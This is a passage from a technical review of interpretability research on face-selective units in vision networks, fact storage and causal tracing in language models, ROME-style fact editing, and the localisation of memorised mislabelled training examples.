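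The findings of Parde and colleagues are compatible with the lesion results because the two studies compared different things. Prince and colleagues looked for units that respond more to faces than to scenes, and found groups whose removal had different effects. Parde and colleagues found that all the units they studied help distinguish one face from another. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had expected this arrangement in 1986, with specialised modules that use distributed patterns inside.

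### Do networks have face units before training?

A unit may respond to faces without having learned about them. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face units in copies of AlexNet with random weights. They showed each network greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with similar brightness, contrast and size. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. With the threshold they used, chance alone should have produced at most about 43.

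Several checks suggested that the preference was real:

- The units responded less to faces whose parts had been rearranged, so they weren't just detecting an eye or a patch of skin.
- They also preferred faces in four sets of pictures that Baek and colleagues had not used to find them.
- The number of face units stayed much the same when the researchers made the random weights far smaller or up to twice as large.
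- A classifier that used only the 465 face units found in one analysis detected faces almost as well as one that used the entire layer.

The units in a network with random weights combine edges and shades in thousands of different ways, and some happen to respond more to the common layout of a face. Baek and colleagues found that such selective units are more likely for categories whose pictures produce similar patterns of activation, which tend to be objects with a simple shape. Of the 1,000 ImageNet categories they tested, 39 had selective units. In the original set of categories, more units were selective for horns (772) than for faces (465).

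Prince and colleagues repeated the search with their own localiser and disagreed with the earlier study on untrained networks and at least one other point.

| | Baek and colleagues | Prince and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last convolutional | First fully connected |
| Selective units without training | 0.6% (faces) | 14.6% (faces, bodies, scenes or words) |
| Selective units after training | Fewer than before | 35.7% |
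| Strength of preference after ImageNet training | Weaker | About twice as strong |
| Do untrained units prefer the same category in new pictures? | Yes | No |

The percentages for untrained units are not comparable between the studies because the layers, categories and statistical tests all differ. These differences may also explain part of the disagreement about training. Baek and colleagues used a face-selectivity index from monkey research, while Prince and colleagues used the size of a statistical test result, averaged over four categories. Baek and colleagues also trained their network to name ImageNet categories, none of which is "face". When they added labelled faces to the training data, the trained network had fewer face units than the untrained one, but those units were more selective.

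The disagreement about new pictures matters more. Baek and colleagues tested mainly with new faces, including computer-generated ones. Prince and colleagues' second picture set also replaced the objects, using a wide variety instead of the original cars and guitars. A random unit might respond to something that distinguishes faces from cars and guitars but not from objects in general. It would then keep responding to new faces but fail to distinguish them from new objects. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

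A control experiment by Le and colleagues supports the more sceptical view. They tested untrained units on ordinary, varied photographs. The best unit scored 67.0 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "no face" every time. Their network had a different design from Baek and colleagues', so the result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that random units detect faces poorly outside carefully matched picture sets. Baek and colleagues themselves found that training with faces made detection more accurate. The evidence therefore suggests that a weak preference for faces can arise by chance, but that training is needed to make it reliable.

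Either way, the random weights contain no information from any photograph, so a preference for faces doesn't by itself show that a network has stored anything about them. Other studies of network activity use random networks as a control for the same reason.

### Networks that trained on objects

A third case, between random weights and training on faces, is a network that has learned about other things. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five image networks trained on a version of ImageNet in which, they report, human faces were blurred. They froze all the weights except those of the last layer, and trained that layer to sort pictures into faces and objects. All five networks sorted more than 97 per cent of new pictures correctly.

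That task may have been easy, because the faces and objects came from different photo collections. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for two habits of human perception in the networks. People often see faces in objects, such as a front door or a plate of food, and they find upside-down faces harder to recognise. The networks classified 13 to 20 per cent of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of ordinary objects, and were 5 to 8 percentage points worse at detecting upside-down faces. Both effects persisted when the researchers also left animals out of the earlier training. The same approach worked for a harder task, telling 1,000 people apart.

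They then examined the units that feed into the last layer. Depending on the network, 10 to 20 per cent of these units were more active when the network classified faces correctly, 20 to 30 per cent were more active when it classified objects correctly, and some were in both groups. A researcher could fairly call the first group face units. But the weights that produce their activity were frozen before the face training began, so everything the network learned from the new faces is in the weights of the last layer, which comes after these units.

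Networks that behave similarly can also rely on different features. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained five networks of the same design on different combinations of tasks and studied how they processed objects that look like faces. Only the network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects relied on face-like features, such as "eyes", when it classified one of these objects as a face. So we can't tell which features a network's units represent just because it detects faces, or even because it makes human-like mistakes.

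### Recognising a particular person

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, connect faces to names and facts. An image network turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. Recognising someone in a new picture is a different ability from memorising one photograph of them from the training data.

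In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models compare faces by how they look or by whom they belong to. They showed a model a face and asked which of four others showed the same person. Some faces belonged to celebrities the model could name, and others to people who don't exist. An image generator produced the test pictures for both groups, with varied poses and lighting. All the faces were of East Asian men, so that the models could not use gender or ethnicity as a shortcut.

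The researchers also tested the model's activations directly, without using its answer. They found which of the four other faces had activations most similar to those for the first face, and counted how often this gave the right match in the best layer.

| Model | Faces | Correct answers | Correct matches from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | Known | 77.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | Unknown | 41.1% | 70.8% |
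| Qwen3VL-8B | Known | 83.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | Unknown | 65.7% | 74.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | Known | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | Unknown | 36.5% | 42.1% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. All three models did better with familiar faces, and their activations contained information that their answers didn't use. Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models convert a familiar face into a name and then compare names, which they can't do for a stranger.

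A language model's last step normally turns its final activations into word predictions. To look for the names, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies this step to the activations of earlier layers to see which word they would predict. For a picture of the singer Jungkook in Gemma3-12B, the words were unrelated until about layer 30. His name appeared at around layer 34, and deeper layers produced "BTS", the name of his group.

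Gemma may store Jungkook earlier than layer 34. The last step of the model only fits the format of the last layer, so earlier layers can contain information in another format without producing a readable word. From layer 4 onwards, known faces produced more distinct sets of words than unknown faces, although the measure fluctuated a lot in the early layers. As with "Seattle" and the Space Needle, the weights responsible could be in any earlier layer, or in the image network.

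The explanation based on names is plausible but not established for faces. Known faces were also easier to match from activations alone, so the models represent them more distinctly whether or not they use the names. In Qwen3VL-8B, the gap in accuracy between matching from activations and the model's best answers was almost the same for known faces (7.6 percentage points) and unknown faces (8.4). The evidence is stronger for abstract shapes. When Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3VL-2B made-up names for random squiggles, its accuracy at matching them rose from 29.0 per cent to between 62.8 and 86.0 per cent, depending on the kind of name. They did not run this experiment with faces.

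### Concentrated in some units, present in many

The evidence suggests that face units also do other work, and that units outside that group carry substantial information about faces. Switching off face units impairs the recognition of dogs and seat belts. Dyck (2025) found that networks trained on objects contain units that respond to both faces and bodies and encode detailed information about each. The localiser used by Prince and colleagues sorts units into groups that don't overlap, which may make the division look cleaner than it is.

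Units other than the face units also carry information about faces. Baek and colleagues found that a classifier could detect faces from units in untrained networks that preferred other objects. Prince and colleagues found something similar when they used their network to predict human brain activity. When they allowed only a few units to contribute, and only with positive weights, the network's face units were usually the best predictors of the brain's face regions. With ordinary regression, which can add and subtract any of the units, the network's scene, body and word units also predicted those regions reasonably well. How localised faces appear therefore depends partly on how freely the experimenter combines units.

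A network's representation of faces can still be called "localised" if the word refers to a statistical concentration. Some units respond much more to faces than others do, and switching them off together has effects that switching off random groups of the same size doesn't. But these units are scattered across layers and don't form a region like a patch of the brain. In a fully connected layer, the order of the units is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections wouldn't change any output.

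The lesions also don't show which weights make a unit respond to faces. When Prince and colleagues switched off the face units in only the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply, while its response to other categories fell much less. The sixth layer's face units depend on weights in all the layers before them.

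## Where do language models keep facts?

Research on facts gets closer to the weights than the work on face units does, because researchers have also tried rewriting the facts themselves.

GPT-J, an open language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". It gives that answer a probability of 0.923, according to Hase and colleagues. The model splits "The Space Needle" into four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", and predicts the next word at the last token of the prompt, "of". At each token, it can use only that token and the ones before it. The whole name is therefore first available at "le", before the rest of the sentence shows which fact about the Space Needle is needed. If the model recalls anything at "le", it has to recall several facts at once, such as the city and the height, and select the city later. Experiments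 suggest that models of this type do roughly that.

### MLP layers as memories

For a token's list of numbers x, we can write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its hidden units:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Here f is the layer's nonlinear function, kᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, and vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it. Each unit then looks like a small memory, with kᵢ as its key and vᵢ as its value. If x has dot products of 2, −1 and 0.5 with three keys, and f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₃.

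In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on a 16-layer language model. They picked ten units at random from each layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each unit most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in those texts. They found at least one for every unit, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the texts. Most patterns in the lower layers concerned wording, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as texts about television shows.

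To interpret the values, the researchers applied the model's final step to each one and noted which word ranked highest. They compared that word with the one that came next in the text that activated the unit most. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5 per cent of units, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. In the first ten layers, they almost never matched. The values clearly contain some information about the next word, but most don't simply encode that word.

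A single unit also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 units. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single unit. So a layer can produce "Seattle" without having a unit for Seattle. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that people can interpret these memories almost as well as sparse autoencoder features, but a pattern that people can name is still far from being a stored fact.

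### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the units behind individual facts. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks and can read the words on both sides. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they gave every MLP unit at the blank a score:

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the unit's normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with that activation. The integral covers activations from zero to w. If we calculate the integral exactly, the score is P(w) − P(0), the drop in that probability when only that unit is switched off.

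Dai and colleagues then narrowed down the list:

1. For each prompt, they kept the units that scored at least a fifth as much as the best one.
2. They repeated this with several wordings of the same fact and kept the units that most wordings shared.
3. They adjusted the required share for each type of fact until the average number of units was between two and five.

They called the remaining units knowledge neurons and found an average of 4.13 per fact. The third step largely determines that average, so the average isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four units.

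Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, for example from 0.80 to 0.57. Doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The reduction is partly a result of the method, which selects neurons whose removal makes the right answer less likely. A more informative test used text from the web. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), but only 0.019 on texts retrieved for the subject alone. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none.

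In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar. They found one BERT unit linked to "this" and "that", and another linked to "these" and "those". Switching off the plural unit also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which comes more often before a plural noun but can come before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the unit reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

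Niu and colleagues also point out that lowering an answer's probability often doesn't change the model's answer. Switching off the grammar units reversed BERT's choice between a correct and an incorrect sentence in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. They argue that MLP weights contain "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Whether that is right depends partly on what we mean by knowledge, but the rest of the model can usually produce the answer without the few units that the method picks out.

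### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method that tests every layer at every token. For the Space Needle it works like this:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher gives the model the prompt, saves all the activations, and notes the probability of "Seattle", P.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the same prompt but adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to P\*.
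3. **Restored run.** The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer replaces the activations with those saved from the clean run. The later layers continue from there, and the probability becomes P_restored.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect = P_restored − P\*

In GPT-J, the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one place brought the probability back to 0.6, the indirect effect of that place would be 0.599, or 65 per cent of the total. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which places matter most.

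Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts stored in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring activations in two areas recovered much of the lost probability.

| Token | What they restored | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject | All activations passed on by layer 15 | 8.7 |
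| Last token of the subject | Outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers | 6.6 |
| Last token of the subject | Outputs of ten neighbouring attention layers | 1.6 |
| Last token of the prompt | Outputs of ten attention layers around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The late site, at the end of the prompt, was expected because the answer has to reach that position for the model to produce it. The early site, at the last token of the subject, was a new finding. It fits the idea that the model recalls information about the Space Needle at "le", mainly in its MLP layers, and that attention later carries some of it to "of".

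Another experiment supports the role of the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored the activations of a low layer at the early site, but held the outputs of the later MLP layers at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the low layer then had little effect, so its influence must normally pass through those MLP layers. Freezing the attention layers in the same way did not reduce the effect nearly as much.

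However, the map is coarser than it looks. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored ten at a time. Some examples also differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi", perhaps because the first word was enough to identify the company.

### How the answer reaches the end of the sentence

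Causal tracing shows which activations can bring back an answer, but not how the model selects "Seattle" from everything it might recall about the Space Needle. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 facts for each. They blocked attention between chosen tokens in several neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They describe three steps:

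1. **The model gathers information about the subject.** In the upper layers, the logit lens finds words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" at the last token of "Iron Man". Nearly half of the top 50 words at this position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the output of early MLP layers cut this share by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent.
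2. **The rest of the prompt reaches the last token.** Blocking attention from the last token to the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent.
3. **Attention extracts the answer from the subject.** Blocking attention to the subject in somewhat higher layers reduced the probability by up to 60 per cent.

The third step involves more than copying. Just before it, the right answer was about 1,000th on average in the logit lens's ranking of words at the subject. After it, the answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2 per cent of the facts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers.

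Some of the information needed for this step seems to be in the attention weights. An attention layer has several parallel parts, called heads, each with its own weights. In 30.2 per cent of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. The test is approximate, because it uses the tokens as they enter the model, not the enriched activations the head receives. But the result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without any MLP layers can store nearly as many facts as ordinary ones. Producing the answer "Seattle" may therefore depend on MLP weights at one stage and attention weights at another.

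### Rewriting a fact

If the MLP layers at the early site hold the fact, changing their weights should change it. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, as a linear associative memory. The key is now the pattern of activity over all the hidden units, and no longer belongs to a single unit. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

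1. **Find the key, k\*.** The researcher records the hidden units at the last token of "Space Needle" and averages them over about 50 prompts that start with different random text.
2. **Find the new value, v\*.** A search finds an output for this MLP layer that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages outputs that also change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't turn into something else.
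3. **Change the matrix.** The new matrix has to return v\* for k\*, and to disturb the values of other keys as little as possible:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value we want, v\*, and the value the matrix returns now, Wk\*. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the change smaller in directions that many other keys use. If we multiply W_new by k\*, the denominator cancels and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. The change is called rank-one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

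We can try this on the memory made of four numbers, W = [[1.4, 0.2], [−0.2, 1.4]]. Its keys are at right angles and have length 1, so C is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. Suppose we want to change the value stored under k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and

W_new = W + [[−0.6, −0.8], [0.6, 0.8]] = [[0.8, −0.6], [0.4, 2.2]].

The new matrix returns (0, 2) for k₁ and still returns (1, −1) for k₂, even though all four of its entries have changed. ROME can therefore edit a single fact even if that fact doesn't have its own weights in the matrix.

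Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the false answer to the true one | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| It does so when the prompt is reworded | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| It still prefers the true answer for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% |

Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Edits to layers near the middle carried over to reworded prompts most often, with a peak at layer 18. That layer is close to the early site, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLP layers there store facts.

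Other tests show how narrow these edits can be. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome instead of Ottawa as Canada's capital, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". When they edited it to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already noted that each edit works in only one direction. The model may have stored the two directions separately, so the one-way edits don't show that ROME changes the wrong weights.

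An edit can also affect far more than the fact it targets. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica. This single edit increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, about fiftyfold. The cause is a known flaw in the original version of ROME. When the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the denominator in ROME's formula can become far too small, which makes the change to the matrix enormous. A corrected version avoids this, but the failure illustrates how much else depends on the same weights.

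### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues averaged results over many facts and found that tracing and editing pointed to roughly the same layers. Hase and colleagues tested whether the two methods also agree for individual facts. If they do, and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, each fact should be easier to edit in its own layer.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and ran causal tracing on its MLP layers, restoring five at a time. Many facts seemed to be outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits. Some appeared in layers 1 to 3, others in layers 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, at nine different layers in turn, and measured success by

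rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6, the layer it usually edits in GPT-J, and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tested except the last. Edits therefore succeeded even in layers where tracing had not located the fact. To see what determined success, they calculated how much of the variation in scores they could predict from two pieces of information.

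| Information used | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in editing success. In most layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was close to zero. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so edits there tended to work slightly worse for facts that tracing had placed in that layer.

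The 94.7 per cent figure probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, since almost every edit outside the last layer succeeded. That would have left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little on a harder test, in which Hase and colleagues measured whether edits carried over to reworded prompts. The choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation, and tracing added just 2.4 points.

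They also tested whether tracing would be more useful under other conditions. They looked separately at 74 facts that seemed to be concentrated in a few layers, switched activations off instead of restoring them, and repeated the main comparison on GPT-2 XL. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the explained variation in rewrite scores. It helped most in a task designed to resemble it, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

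### Why tracing and editing disagree

Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply, since each layer adds its output to the same list of numbers. As a simplified example, suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 5. An edit to layer 15 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, although all the weights that produced "Seattle" are still there.

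ROME is well suited to overriding because it searches for whatever output will produce the new answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that, in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit roughly amounts to changing the activations along a single direction. It also shows that some such directions change the model's answer from Paris to Rome, but stop working when researchers remove the part that normally doesn't affect the output. The paper therefore predicts that successful edits will exist in MLP layers whether or not those layers recall the fact.

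An edited fact can also look different inside the model from one learned in training. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, a word related to South Africa first appeared among the ten most likely next words at layer 39, and "South" became the most likely at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was already the most likely by layer 24. This is only one example, but it suggests that the edit did not simply replace one stored country with another.

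These results don't show that causal tracing is wrong. Hase and colleagues say that it measures something different, namely which activations carry information about the fact. Tracing also helped identify the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. It was much less useful for choosing which layer to edit.

As with a probe, though, the weights that store the fact could be in any layer up to the restored one, or in the attention layers that extract the answer later. Restoring only MLP outputs narrows this down, but some of those MLP layers may just recognise that "Space" and "Needle" together name a landmark, which the model has to do before it can recall the city.

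Editing has a similar limitation, since it shows which weights can change an answer but not which ones produced it before the edit. Even if tracing and editing had identified the same layer, the fact could have been stored elsewhere, and that layer could just have been a convenient place to change the answer. Neither method shows which weights training changed because of the fact.

### The same fact in different words

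If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, rewording the prompt shouldn't change that location much. Benz and colleagues tested this with a few prompts in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest tracing effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
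| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

All five layers are in the same broad region of a 48-layer model, so the early site stays in roughly the same place after rewording. The exact layer changes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use tracing to choose a single layer to edit. Restoring many layers at once also blurs the peak, so a shift of a few layers doesn't necessarily mean that the model recalls the fact somewhere else. The researchers present these examples as a starting point for a larger study.

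The Space Needle prompts also show how wording can mislead. "Seattle" was among the ten most likely next words as early as layer 2 or 3, long before the layers that tracing picked out. Benz and colleagues think the model was reacting to "downtown", which often precedes a city's name. When they moved "downtown" to an earlier part of the sentence, the early "Seattle" disappeared. An experimenter using only the logit lens might have taken the early "Seattle" as a sign that the model had already recalled the fact.

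### Do other models follow the same pattern?

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now old and small. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families. It confirmed that early MLP layers are important for recalling facts in GPT models, but found that models based on Qwen relied more on attention.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested models that start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Every token can also draw on the tokens after it, so the model doesn't have to gather information about the Space Needle at "le", the last token of the name, before processing the rest of the prompt.

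Park and Jo nevertheless found the same two sites when they compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary language models of similar size. In all four models, restoring the early to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject brought back much of the answer, as did restoring attention in the upper layers at the answer position. Dream began as a copy of the Qwen model it was compared with, so it may have inherited the pattern. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, which makes its result more convincing. Early attention layers also had an effect in Dream and the Qwen model, which partly supports the 2025 comparison, but the MLP layers had a larger one.

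The early site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the models predicted with equal confidence. Editing also worked best at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the layers found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them out.

An edit in the right place could still fail because of the way a diffusion model generates text. Changing Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami" requires at least two tokens, and the model may fill in one before the other. The original editing method searches for a value that works when both are blank, and its edits became much less reliable as answers got longer. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, they recovered most of the lost performance.

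Models that listen to speech may also keep facts in the network that processes audio. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2-Audio, in which an audio network processes the sound and passes the result to a language model. They played it spoken prompts with noise added where the subject was spoken. Restoring late layers of the audio network had a strong effect, especially at the first word of the subject. Among the language model's MLP layers, the middle ones had the largest effect.

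Chung and colleagues conclude that the audio network and the language model encode facts jointly, but the audio result has a simpler explanation. The noise prevents the system from recognizing the name. By the late audio layers, the network has probably identified most of what the speaker said, so restoring those layers would give the language model the name again, even if the audio network contained no facts about the name's owner.

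They also argue that tracing is a useful guide to editing in this system, which seems to contradict Hase and colleagues. Their main evidence is a comparison of edits in the three layers with the strongest tracing effects. In the audio network, edits at the first word of the subject scored slightly higher than at the last word, in line with the tracing results. But the order of the layers doesn't support the claim. In the language model, the scores at the last word of the subject were as follows.

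| Layer | Rank by tracing effect | Overall editing score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 56.47 |
| 10 | 2 | 57.63 |
| 8 | 3 | 63.88 |

The layer that tracing ranked highest was the worst of the three to edit. The comparison also leaves out layers with weak tracing effects, which are needed to test whether tracing helps at all. In GPT-J, those layers were often just as easy to edit as those with strong effects.

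## Can one memorised example be found and removed?

A fact such as the location of the Space Needle appears in many texts, so a network learns it over many training steps. A single training example should be easier to trace. Researchers can choose the example, train a network on it and check that the network has memorised it. If they then find the units or weights responsible and switch them off, the network should forget that example and keep everything else. This could also be used, for example, to remove a private photograph from a finished model without training a new one.

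### Wrong labels in image classifiers

The cleanest way to study memorisation is to give some training pictures random wrong labels. Nothing in a picture of a cat suggests the label "lorry", so a network that gives this answer must have memorised it.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels in three standard collections of small pictures, then trained networks on these collections until the networks reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. In three experiments, they found little support for earlier studies' conclusion that the early layers of such networks learn general patterns and the last few layers memorise the exceptions.

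They began with gradient accounting, which measures how strongly each group of pictures pushes on each layer's weights during training. In total, the mislabelled pictures pushed about as hard as the correctly labelled ones, although there were nine times as many correctly labelled pictures. No layer stood out as the one the wrong labels influenced most. In every layer, the two groups pushed in nearly opposite directions. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite, stayed below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

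The layer rewinding experiment returned one layer of a finished network to the weights it had earlier in training. Up to the 30th pass through the data, the network had reproduced fewer than 20 per cent of the wrong labels, yet rewinding a single layer to that period often left the memorised answers intact. Rewinding the last layers had little effect, and the layers that mattered most differed between network designs.

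Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled pictures, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, even though the retraining had not included those pictures. The other layers must have kept enough information to produce the wrong labels.

This test is conclusive only when the wrong labels come back. If they don't, the retrained layer may have found another way to classify the correctly labelled pictures. When one layer was retrained on handwritten digits, more than 70 per cent of the wrong labels had come back partway through, but fewer than 10 per cent remained at the end.

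Since no layer seemed to be responsible, Maini and colleagues turned to individual units. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, they searched for the unit that mattered most to that picture's answer and least to the answers for other pictures. They switched it off and repeated the search until the picture's answer changed. (In a convolutional layer, they switched off a whole filter at a time.) Changing the answer took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units came from many layers, mostly the same ones for both groups.

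The number of units the search has to remove also depends on how strongly the rest of the network favours a different answer, so a count of about five doesn't show that the network stores each wrong label in about five units. The network has learned from thousands of other pictures what cats look like, so a small disturbance may be enough to turn a memorised "lorry" back into "cat". A correctly labelled cat has no such strong alternative, which could be why the search had to remove three times as many units. Similarly, in the memory made of four numbers, deleting one entry could change an answer that depended on all four.

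### Wrong labels in language tasks

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran similar experiments on text. They further trained four small 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They changed 15 per cent of the labels at random.

They also tested their methods before relying on them, which few localisation studies do. In a control experiment, they let training on the mislabelled task change only two layers, so they knew where the memorised labels had to be. Retraining layers, as Maini and colleagues had done, found those two layers almost every time, and so did swapping layers with a copy of the model trained on the correct labels. The top choices of two other methods were each right only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. One measured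 which layers would have to change most to forget the labels, and the other trained a probe to tell mislabelled examples from the rest. The comparison somewhat favours retraining and swapping, because both replace whole layers and the control experiment confined memorisation to whole layers.

Changing any one layer usually reversed less than 15 per cent of the memorisation. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to reverse it completely. Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, the opposite of what older work on images had suggested. The pattern depended on the task, with late layers mattering more for sorting texts by topic than for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In general, the better a model did on new examples of a task, the later the layers in which it memorised the exceptions.

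Dankers and Titov tracked mislabelled examples through the model by calculating the average activations for each class at every layer. A mislabelled text began near the average for its true class and moved towards the average for its false class over many layers. Replacing the bottom six layers prevented this shift in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. Changing the early layers may work better because the example has not yet moved far.

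Like Maini and colleagues, Dankers and Titov found that no single layer holds the memorised labels. They only tested layers, so their results don't confirm that a few units hold the labels. They also analysed the mislabelled examples as a group, so some individual examples may depend on fewer layers than the group does.

### Images that a generator copies

Diffusion image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly when given its training caption. Researchers can use these copies to test methods for finding and removing memorised examples without artificial labels, on pictures that somebody might want removed.

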